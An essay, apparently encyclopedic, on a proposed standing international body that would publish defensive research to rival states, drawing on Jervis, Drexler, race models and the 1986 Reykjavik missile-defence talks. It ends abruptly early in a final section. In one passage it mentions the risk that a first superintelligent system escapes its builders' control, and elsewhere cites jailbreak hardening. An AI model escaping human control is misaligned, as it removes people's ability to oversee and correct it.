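# A standing international body for shared defensive research as a stabiliser in arms races

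## What the proposed body is and the problem it addresses

A standing international body for shared defensive research is a proposed institution that would study how to defend against attack and publish the results to every party in an arms race. An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up military or technological strength in response to the other. Proponents hope that rivals who rely on the same defences will feel less need to out-build each other and will share an interest in keeping those defences sound. The main current case is the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), though most of the reasoning behind the proposal comes from the study of older weapons.

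### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race that neither of them wants. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) noted that states seldom have the options of a householder, who can put bars on the windows or move to a quieter street without worrying anyone but criminals.

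Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. The Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the Royal Navy. Jervis thinks Germany did intend its fleet for use against Britain. But the British fleet would have threatened Germany whatever British ministers intended. Ministers could not have solved this problem by promising restraint, because no government can bind its successors.

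### Two variables and four situations

According to Jervis, how bad the security dilemma gets depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard or costly it is to attack compared with defending, and on whether anyone can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

The balance affects how much each side in an arms race must spend to answer the other. Suppose that 50 cents of defence cancels a dollar of new offence. If one state spends an extra $100 million on arms, its rival can restore its own safety for $50 million, and the first state, if it reacts at all, needs only $25 million more, so the exchange dies out. If cancelling a dollar takes two dollars, each response is larger than the last. The balance also matters in a crisis, when the forces on each side are already fixed and leaders must decide whether to strike or wait. If striking first brings an advantage, the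 fear of being attacked becomes a reason to attack. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by going first.

Both conditions were present in the summer of 1914. On land, each side thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, so the armies rushed. At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications would defeat a sudden assault, so the navies prepared to defend. The generals were wrong about the land war, where defence turned out to be very strong. Jervis even argues that if leaders had understood the technology they already had, Europe would have been in the safest of his four situations. If he is right, Europe lacked knowledge about defence more than it lacked defence itself, and a research body could supply such knowledge.

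The second variable, how easily offence can be told from defence, affects what states can learn from each other's weapons purchases. A state that buys only fortifications, fixed guns and warning systems cannot invade anyone, and its neighbours can see that. If it later starts buying heavy tanks and mobile siege guns, they have time to respond. But the line between offence and defence is hard to draw. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time on it, and the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga concluded that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British Foreign Secretary John Simon replied that even if the boundary is blurred, many cases fall clearly on one side or the other. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon but concedes that some cases are awkward. Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, seem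 clearly defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover.

Putting the two variables together gives four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best protection. | The dilemma remains, but each side's arms protect it more than they threaten the other, so both can be fairly safe. |
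| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, since states can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may still succeed. Offensive purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it, comes close to the doubly dangerous case. Jervis places most of history at the top right, where walls and obstacles favour the defender but the armies behind them can also attack. His example for the bottom row is nuclear submarines. Their missiles give a state second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, and in the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. If nobody can find the submarines, each side can build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond. If submarine-hunting becomes very effective,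 offence and defence can still be told apart, but offence has the advantage and the calm is fragile.

A body that did defensive research and published it would aim to move a race towards the bottom right of the table. Cheaper and better defences shift the balance towards the defender. Defences with published designs should also be easier to recognise as defences.

### What would make it a defensive research body

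The proposed body has four defining features. It is permanent, because attackers adapt and a defence that worked last year may not work this year. No single rival controls it, since few governments would trust their safety to something their opponent had designed alone. It produces research as well as collecting it, because states have reasons to hold back their best work. It publishes to all parties, including those that other members distrust.

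The body would research defensive technology, which lowers the harm an attack can do and adds little to the power to attack. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, illustrates what this might include. He imagines a city in 2042 facing a new virus. Wastewater monitoring has stopped earlier outbreaks, a software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and open instructions will soon allow any modern medical facility to make a vaccine. In computer security, the equivalent would be code that is hard to break into and fixes for flaws in code already in use.

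Several more familiar institutions do related work. An inspectorate, for example, checks that parties keep an agreement. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes one for AI, which would monitor development and enforce bans on large training runs. It would restrain the dangerous activity directly, whereas a defensive research body would leave that activity alone and try to reduce its effects.

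An alliance's research programme may do the same kind of work as the proposed body, but for its members. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, calls for a "defensive agenda" on AI and ties it to securing an advantage for the United States and its democratic allies. Rivals may see that as another reason to speed up.

A scientific assessment panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reviews existing research and reports the overall conclusions to governments. A joint laboratory for frontier technology does original research, but its purpose is to build the most powerful systems, which are often what the rivals are racing to develop.

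### The argument for it

The case for the body is a chain of five premises, and a break anywhere would sink it.

The proposal requires someone to be able to identify defensive research. The interwar conferences suggest that this is possible in clear cases and hopeless in some others. The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises a further worry, that a defence protects whatever is already there, good or bad. In its example, research that makes AI models harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules) also benefits a dictator who uses such models to watch the population. This is a serious objection to calling all defence good. It is a weaker objection to the argument about arms races, because the people harmed in the example are the dictator's own subjects rather than a rival state.

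The research must also help defenders more than attackers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that investment in defence can keep up with the misuse of AI, because some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to develop than to defend against. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI and strategy, suggests a way round this in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. He says the usual comparison assumes that both sides deploy on roughly the same scale. If AI makes production cheap enough, states could deploy overwhelming numbers of defences, and a defence that loses one-for-one might still win if it outnumbers the attack a hundred to one. That could well be true of interceptors or sensors. But the approach needs inspection or monitoring to verify that nobody is expanding offence at the same rate, and a research body could not provide that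 simply by publishing.

All parties must also be able to use the results. A vaccine recipe does little for a country with no facilities to make the vaccine, and a software patch protects only the machines it is installed on.

If rival governments do use the results, the argument continues, they will want them to work. If two rivals run their power grids on the same hardened software, either one that finds a flaw and tells nobody leaves its own grid open to anyone else who finds it. This gives them a common interest that rivals rarely have, but an incomplete one, since a government could secretly fix its own copy and keep the flaw to use against the other.

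Finally, all of this has to lower the pressure to race. Jervis supports this step by arguing that a state that can survive a surprise, or withstand being cheated, can wait and see what its rival does. But his reasoning covers races driven by fear, and states also arm for other reasons. He describes Americans who wanted to match Soviet missile numbers even if the American ability to retaliate was in no danger, because falling behind might look like weakness. He also thinks that Britain's readiness to believe Hitler had limited grievances and would settle down in a fairer international system helped destroy Europe. Shared defences might make an aggressor less likely to succeed, but they would not remove the wish to attack.

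### Where the idea comes from

No existing institution appears to have all four features, and the closest proposals each cover only part of such a body.

The central idea seems to be more than two thousand years old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. To make aggression impractical, they also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack.

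The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a principle for research funders and regulators. It emphasised timing, because a protective technology does most good if it arrives before the danger it protects against.

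"Defensive acceleration" is more recent. Buterin introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen had argued for technological progress almost without reservation. Buterin abbreviates it to d/acc, where the "d" stands for decentralised and democratic as well as defensive and differential. The label def/acc, which the British start-up investor Entrepreneur First uses for one of its programmes, refers only to defence. As *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes, Buterin puts more weight than Bostrom did on speeding up defence and less on slowing down offence. He has since softened this position. In *d/acc* he says the most compelling objection he received is that there may be too little time to rely on defence alone, and he considers measures as strong as a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent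 for a year or two. A defensive research body would only speed up defence, which is half of Bostrom's idea, so anyone convinced by that objection will want other measures as well.

The phrase has also entered national policy. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that the United States should deliberately accelerate defensive and beneficial technologies, because AI progress will not by default neutralise the risks it creates. Their argument does not require the United States to share the results with a rival.

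Buterin would probably be uneasy about a standing international body. He wants defences that do not depend on handing power to a central authority, and he warns that the risk often comes from the centre. One of his examples is the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air. A body that only published findings and could not compel anyone would avoid part of this criticism. But it could still be wrong, and if every country had built its defences on the same mistaken finding, they would all be exposed at once.

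On the strategic side, Drexler comes closest to this proposal. In *Coercive Cooperation* he uses a stylised table of payoffs to argue that great powers should steer an AI arms race towards defensive systems they can verify, and he ties this to Jervis's two variables. He wants open analysis, deeper and more rigorous than human experts could manage, to show sceptical governments that stable defence is feasible. This is work for a research body, but he writes about contingency plans and informal dialogue between rivals, and does not say who would continue the research from year to year.

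Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports a joint call by Chinese and Western scientists for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities, mainly so that they can develop regulations and eventually audit them. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard, in return, gives up the most dangerous line of research. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In their model, the leader can stop sharing if the laggard resumes the race. A defensive research body would give up that leverage because it would publish to everyone, including any that resumed the race.

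## How shared defence could slow a race

A defence slows an arms race by changing what governments expect an attack to achieve. Suppose the research body publishes a method for hardening the software that runs power grids, and engineers in two rival countries test it, find that it works and install it. Each government now has less to fear from a cyberattack on its own grid and knows that attacking the other's grid is less promising. A ministry that wants money for new cyberweapons then has a weaker case, because the weapons would achieve less and the rival has less reason to use its own. Officials in both countries can reason this way, and if one government holds back, the other can more easily do the same.

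### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each own something worth 100 to the other. An attack costs 30 to launch and succeeds half the time. The expected gain from attacking is 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, so each country has a reason to attack and to fear attack. If both install a defence that cuts the chance of success to 0.2, the expected gain becomes 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10. Neither country then gains by attacking, and each can work out that its rival doesn't either.

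If only A has the defence, B's attack on A is worth −10, but A's attack on B is still worth 20. B is in as much danger as before and has lost most of its ability to threaten A in return. That loss matters because countries often hold back from attacking for fear of retaliation. We can include this fear by assuming that a country which fends off an attack always strikes back, and that the original attacker loses 100 if the counterattack succeeds.

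| Who has the defence | Value to A of attacking B | Value to B of attacking A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −5 | −5 |
| A only | 10 | −50 |
| Both | −26 | −26 |

With no defences anywhere, fear of a counterattack is barely enough to keep the peace. Once A alone has the defence, B's counterattack works only one time in five, and attacking B becomes worthwhile for A. B could restore the balance by raising that chance from 0.2 to more than 0.4, but it would need offensive weapons to do so, and A would notice B acquiring them. If B also gets the defence, A's payoff from attacking falls to −26 and B no longer needs the weapons. Sharing has a downside for A, because B would expect to lose less by attacking A than before. But B would still expect to lose, and A no longer faces a frightened neighbour that is building up its forces.

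The illustration also shows that a real improvement in defence can fail to deter an attack. Leaving counterattacks aside, attacking is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 0.3, so a defence that cut the chance from 0.5 to 0.35 would still leave attacking worth 5. The size of the prize matters just as much. If winning were worth 200, attacking would be worthwhile even at a success rate of 0.2. This is a serious difficulty for AI races, because many people who want to race expect the winner to gain overwhelming power.

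Leaders also act on their own estimate of the odds. If B's generals think half their attacks would still succeed, they will plan as if the defence did not exist.

### Drexler's payoff table

Drexler thinks that a mistaken belief about defence is what keeps great powers racing. In *Coercive Cooperation*, which he published in May 2025, he gives each of two powers a choice between cooperating on defensive stability and seeking domination. Deterrence is not a separate option, because when nobody can judge the balance of forces, a state arming to deter its rival looks just like a state arming to defeat it. He assigns these payoffs:

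| | B seeks defensive stability | B seeks domination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A seeks defensive stability** | 95 each | A gets −100, B gets 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | A gets 100, B gets −100 | ±100? for each |

The question mark is Drexler's. He explains it in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), arguing that no state can know which AI methods will work, what weapons they will make possible or how much a rival has already stolen. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. Deep technical uncertainty is also a central theme of an analysis published by OpenAI that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders.

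According to Drexler, even ending this uncertainty would be dangerous. A state that became sure it was losing might attack while it still could, perhaps by detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude to wreck data centres without directly killing anyone.

Mutual defence looks far better than an arms race, but Drexler argues that governments reject it because they believe it is technically impossible. No state will accept subordination either, which rules out the outcomes where one side dominates the other and leaves only the race. He finds their doubt about defence odd, since people commonly assume that superintelligent AI could do almost anything, yet take for granted that it could not provide a stable defence.

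Drexler wants open analysis to change this belief. Analysts would publicly compare the strategies that defensive systems and verification make possible, and each government could have its own experts look for flaws. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler says the AI systems doing the analysis need not be impartial or even trustworthy, because systems with different biases can check one another. This helps a research body, whose members would probably never agree on one AI system to trust.

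He does not expect analysis to be enough, because military establishments are organised around winning and each side will fear that the other is using cooperation as cover. He therefore proposes that governments keep competing for now while analysts prepare contingency plans for a late switch to defence. Weapons makers and intelligence agencies would have a large part in building the new systems, which should weaken their opposition. But if skills and factories developed for offence can serve defence so easily, a government could presumably return them to offence.

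### Where the payoffs come from

Drexler did not estimate the table's numbers from data. The 95 rests on a forecast that advanced AI will make everyone so rich that conquering a rival would add little. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* he argues that the prospect of far greater resources can reduce the incentive for conflict, even though dividing them remains zero-sum. He concedes in a footnote that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and of reclaiming sacred national soil. This matters because territory and status are among the main things rival powers quarrel about.

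Suppose the numbers are right and an uncontrolled race is an even bet between 100 and −100, worth zero on average. Each power then does better by seeking domination, whether its rival chooses defence (100 rather than 95) or also seeks domination (zero rather than −100). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Convincing both governments that mutual defence is feasible would not remove the incentive to seek domination.

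Verification might deter cheating. If a state caught cheating simply returns to the race, then on Drexler's numbers a detection rate of just over 5 per cent is enough to make cheating unattractive. If victory is worth 150 to a state with old grievances, the rate has to be about 37 per cent. Drexler says that the powers would need mutual confidence, and that the path to defence must include confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a state's intentions easier to read. His argument depends on these at least as much as on the technical analysis.

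*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma, in which states race only if they expect others to. The paper accepts the usual argument for racing, that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But it argues that this prospect gives rivals good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The state that finishes first may also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army, and if it keeps control, whoever runs the system could overpower that state's own democracy. The paper concludes that winning is worth less than mutual restraint.

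A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, but it is still hard to escape when misplaced trust is catastrophic. If the winner's payoff in Drexler's table falls from 100 to 90, cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation. But a power should cooperate only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that its rival will too, because it loses 100 if the rival does not.

In the table, Drexler keeps the loser's payoff at −100 whatever defences the loser has built, but a well-defended state should lose much less if its rival turns out to be aggressive. If the loss were 10, being two-thirds sure that the rival was not aggressive would be enough. This seems to be a better argument for a defensive research body than Drexler's, since it requires neither universal abundance nor much trust.

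### Whether AI makes strong defence feasible

Drexler expects provably secure software to come first, because AI is already speeding up programming and theorem proving. Secure software makes it possible to build monitoring systems that reveal only agreed facts. Much greater manufacturing capacity comes later, and the overwhelming deployment of defensive weapons comes last because it depends on all the rest. If he has the order right, a research body founded soon could do useful work on software almost at once, but the race would continue while it waited for the physical defences on which most of his argument relies. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists questions he has left underexplored, including how such a highly capable world could fail.

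The political scientist James Fearon is more doubtful. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI that could match or exceed people across a general range of tasks will not provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. The task is enormously complex, nobody can test the system under real conditions, and the attacker can respond with decoys or other ways of delivering the weapons.

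For much the same reasons, Fearon thinks AI will not allow a state to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single blow. On this view, a state can achieve neither the complete security in Drexler's table nor the complete victory that makes the race look worth winning. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Great powers could cooperate against that danger without reducing their ability to deter each other.

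Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it feared that its rival would soon be able to launch a disarming first strike, even if no such strike was possible. A research body could then reduce the danger by showing convincingly that existing defences would work, without inventing new ones.

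*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to suggest that growing investment by both sides may favour offence at first and defence later. When few people are looking for flaws in software, attackers can usually find one that the defenders missed, but with enough searching the defenders find nearly all of them. AI that multiplies the effort of both sides could therefore worsen security before improving it.

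### If one side disagrees

If A is convinced by the analysis but B still wants to dominate, Drexler advises A to press B to accept an arrangement that would benefit them both. He calls this coercive cooperation. He borrows the strategic theorist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat is a promise to punish, and B may not believe it if the punishment would also hurt A. A warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway. "This race could destroy us both" is a warning, and B's own analysts can judge whether it is true. Drexler assumes that some of them already agree with A, so he advises against a visible confrontation. He adds that B is welcome to apply the same pressure to A.

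He also thinks that if B understands mutual security is feasible and rejects it, A can treat this as a sign of hostile intent and step up its military preparations. But it is hard for A to know whether B has understood. B's experts may honestly doubt the analysis, especially if it relies on AI systems made by A's companies. A would then mistake doubt for hostility and arm, and B would take this as proof that the offer had been a trick, which would revive the security dilemma.

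A body that belonged to neither side could make this mistake less likely. If B's scientists had worked on the research and could repeat it themselves, honest doubt would be rarer and A could learn more from a refusal. Publishing the designs also gives B a way out that a secret programme would not. If A installs the defences and B declines, B is exposed, as in the one-sided case above, but it can end that exposure whenever it likes by using the same designs.

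### What rivals know about each other

Formal models suggest that openness does not always calm a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it does not, everyone suffers a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from zero, where it does not care who succeeds, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

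Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, disaster becomes more likely as the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong team will also cut corners if it sees a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues note the exception in the bottom row. When enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

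*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, in which the highest score always wins. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, and the earlier model becomes the extreme case. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, which in one simulation means above 6. Below that, cutting corners gives too little advantage to justify the risk, and a competitor that can see it is far behind tends to give up. Knowing nobody's capabilities, including one's own, is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

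Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to show public and private knowledge each causing trouble. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Americans could not check, assumed they were well behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it set off the space race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is correct.

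Both models deal with information about how close a rival is to winning, whereas a defensive research body would publish defences that each side could use to make losing less harmful. In the models, this works like a reduction in enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the new technology would greatly increase the winner's power. They doubt that states would take great risks to build a slightly better fighter jet, since losing that race would do them little harm. Good shared defences could slightly reduce the harm of losing a race to build powerful AI, and so reduce the reason to take risks. In the table above, halving enmity while maximum capability stays at 2 lowers the risk of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent when everyone's capabilities are public. Disaster here means an accident with the technology, so the figures do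 not measure the risk of war.

In practice, it is hard to share defensive research without revealing capabilities. If a national laboratory gives the body fixes for a thousand previously unknown software flaws, its rivals learn how good its AI is at finding flaws. The body could limit this by pooling contributions and publishing them without naming the contributors.

Defensive research may also contain methods that help a laggard catch up. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing a moderately hostile competitor does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Research that closed the gap could therefore bring the technology into use sooner, even if nobody intended it to.

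### When partial progress makes things worse

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that better defence can do harm even when both sides have it. They extend a model of Fearon's in which two states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack, and a war ends with one of them eliminated. In their model, the states are best off when defence has a strong advantage, worst off when neither offence nor defence has much of an advantage, and somewhere in between when offence is very strong.

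Bressler and colleagues measure offensive advantage as the ratio by which the defender's forces must outnumber the attacker's to make the fight even. When defence is strong, a small army is enough to deter attack. As offence improves, deterrence costs more, until the states can no longer afford it and go to war. Beyond that point, further offensive advantage makes the war cheaper. With equal forces, a little extra spending on arms affects the result most when the ratio is one to one. At ten to one, it adds only about a third as much to the attacker's chance of winning, because striking first matters more than having the larger army. Wars are also shorter at higher ratios. The formulas treat a war as a series of operations, any of which may end in stalemate, and give an average of two operations at one to one and 1.1 at ten to one.

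They find the same pattern in Napoleon's campaigns. Prussia's rich farmland and short distances favoured the attacker, and in 1806 he invaded with 160,000 men and reached Berlin in 19 days. Russia's size and poverty favoured the defender, so in 1812 he spent months assembling an army of 685,000. Most of them died, deserted or were captured.

If AI gave attackers a ten-to-one advantage and a research body reduced it to parity, the rivals might respond by spending more on arms, and any war between them would probably last longer. A strong defensive advantage would leave everyone better off, but the body might run out of ideas or money before reaching it. This is an argument for concentrating on areas where defence could gain a clear advantage, perhaps including software, rather than making modest gains everywhere.

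The benefits that the model shows when offence has the advantage are a poor argument for leaving it that way, because they come from conquest. One state takes over the other and never has to pay for an army again, as when Qin Shi Huang ended China's Warring States period by conquering the other kingdoms in nine years. This counts as an improvement only if the winner's gains can make up for the elimination of the loser. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution, noting how often leaders have started wars they expected to be quick, only to face years of attrition.

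Bressler and colleagues' result also fails when war is so destructive that even certain victory would not be worth having. No country then has reason to attack, whatever the balance between offence and defence, and they suggest that nuclear weapons may now have made this true for many countries. The trap they describe would probably not arise between the United States and China from partial progress in protecting power grids or hospitals. But this depends on each country's ability to do the other unbearable damage, and Bressler and colleagues note that effective missile defences would weaken that ability.

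## When a shared defence makes a first strike more tempting

Nuclear missile defence is the hardest case for anyone who wants rivals to share their defences. Missile shields could make each country readier to start a nuclear war and more afraid that the other will, even if both have identical shields and cannot use them to invade or bomb anyone.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Zala, in a commentary on American missile defence policy, explains that neither side will strike first if each is sure that doing so would bring nuclear retaliation. Leaders can then wait in a crisis, a condition known as crisis stability. Under this arrangement, which strategists call mutual assured destruction, each population is kept safe by being left exposed to the other side's missiles. A shield that could stop the retaliation would remove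 the reason to hold back from a first strike.

### The same shield on both sides

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each have 100 nuclear warheads, five on each of 20 missiles. A knows where 16 of B's missiles are and can destroy them by firing two warheads at each. B then has 20 warheads left. Without a shield, all 20 hit A, and that damage outweighs anything A could gain by striking first. If A has a shield that stops 20 warheads, B's retaliation does A no harm.

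Giving B the same shield does not help much. A's first strike used only 32 of its 100 warheads, so A can fire another 20 to use up B's interceptors.

| Who has the shield | Warheads A fires | B's warheads destroyed | B's warheads left | Warheads that hit A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 32 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| A only | 32 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 52 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

B can now do the same to A. In a crisis, either country may lose most of its weapons if it waits but escape unhurt if it strikes first, so both governments could decide that striking first is safer, even if both want peace.

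The shield helps an attacker far more than a victim. It stops only 20 of the 100 warheads in a full attack, but it stops all 20 that the victim has left after a first strike. Sharing the defence in the earlier illustration kept the peace because that defence worked equally well against an attack and a counterattack.

No real leader could be so confident, because nobody can rehearse a nuclear war and one warhead getting through could destroy a city. According to Krivolapov's *Incongruous Concepts*, Russian and American experts still see missile defence mainly as a cause of arms races, and some even think an American shield would steady a crisis with Moscow. But B's generals have to plan for the possibility that A's shield works. Suppose A can always find and destroy four-fifths of B's missiles, and B wants to be sure of landing 20 warheads. Without a shield, B needs 100 warheads. If A's shield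 can stop 20, B needs 40 to survive the first strike, so it could build another 100. If B can hide the new warheads, it needs only 20 more.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, agreeing not to build nationwide missile defences. *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* describes the years before the treaty as an era of unrestrained competition in both offence and defence.

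Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, later gave President Reagan his own account of the treaty's origins, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He said that responsible leaders had discussed the matter for years and concluded that a working shield was impossible, and that trying to build one would fuel the arms race and prevent any cuts in nuclear weapons. He was arguing about missile defence at the time, so his account was not neutral. But it fits the arithmetic above, in which even a modest shield gives the other side a reason to double its arsenal.

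In its final form, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side 100 ground-based interceptors. By 1986 the Soviet Union had roughly 9,000 warheads on ballistic missiles. Even if an American first strike had destroyed 80 per cent of them, 1,800 would have remained, and 100 interceptors would have made little difference.

Panda (2026) points out in *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome* that the treaty permitted limited missile defences that helped nuclear forces survive an attack. Interceptors around a missile field protect the ability to retaliate, so they make a first strike less attractive.

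Reagan disliked the arrangement and told Gorbachev that the treaty's only assurance of safety was the threat to blow up the other side in return. NIPP (2022), an American defence think tank, makes the related criticism that the theory presumes every rational leader will be cautious when exposed to annihilation. That is a fair worry about accidents and reckless leaders, but it does not show that a shield would make cautious leaders any safer from each other.

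### Reagan's offer to share

Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to find ways of shooting down missiles, including with weapons in space. He wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, wrote in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that it had few if any technical accomplishments after three years.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev proposed deep cuts in nuclear weapons and wanted SDI to stay in the laboratory during the cuts. Reagan wanted both the cuts and the missile shield, which he offered to share.

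The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that on the first afternoon Reagan offered to agree at once to a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence, in conjunction with eliminating ballistic missiles. The next morning he spoke of a binding treaty to share any research that showed defensive potential. He said America would do this out of self-interest, because technology available to everyone would not threaten anyone, which is close to the argument for a defensive research body.

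The American offer to share its missile defence was vague about what the Soviet Union would get and when. The U.S. State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) contains the American text from the last afternoon. Neither side would withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Both would halve their strategic weapons in the first five years and eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, after which either could deploy defences. The text did not mention sharing, but Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States would make the defence available if the Soviet side wanted it.

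Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not sell his country oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. He said it would be "a second American Revolution" if the United States handed over its high technology. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

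Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the offer. Blanton and Savranskaya write in *Reykjavik* that not one member of Reagan's cabinet believed the United States could or would share SDI. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, thought military and intelligence officials would never have agreed to open their laboratories. Reagan may have been sincere, but he would be out of office long before 1996, so he was promising that a later president would hand over a technology that did not yet exist.

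The talks broke down over testing. Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory, and Gorbachev would not sign without that limit. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, a Soviet record, shows him objecting to the United States taking SDI into space while both countries cut their nuclear weapons. He feared the Americans would be ready to deploy it by the end of the ten years.

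The worked example shows why the timing mattered. If both countries cut their arsenals to 50 warheads, a first strike that destroys 80 per cent leaves ten, and a shield half as good is enough to stop them. Reagan replied that nobody could launch a first strike once the missiles were gone, and that the shield would then be like a gas mask kept after a ban on poison gas. That is reasonable for the end of the process, but not for the years of cuts before it. Even at the end, a country that cheated would have the same protection from honest countries as they had from it.

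Fear of a first strike was probably not Gorbachev's only motive. He told Reagan that SDI was of no military concern to the Soviet Union at present and that any Soviet response would be "asymmetrical". His scientists had advised him that decoys and extra launchers could defeat it cheaply. Yonas thinks exaggerated claims from the Soviet military industry, which wanted money for its own space weapons, influenced him more. Gorbachev also believed his country was at the limit of what it could spend on an arms race. On 30 October he accepted tests in the air and at ground sites, though still not in space. The Americans declined to discuss the offer.

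### What an independent body would have changed

Gorbachev refused both because he did not believe the promise to share and because he thought a shield would be dangerous while the cuts were under way.

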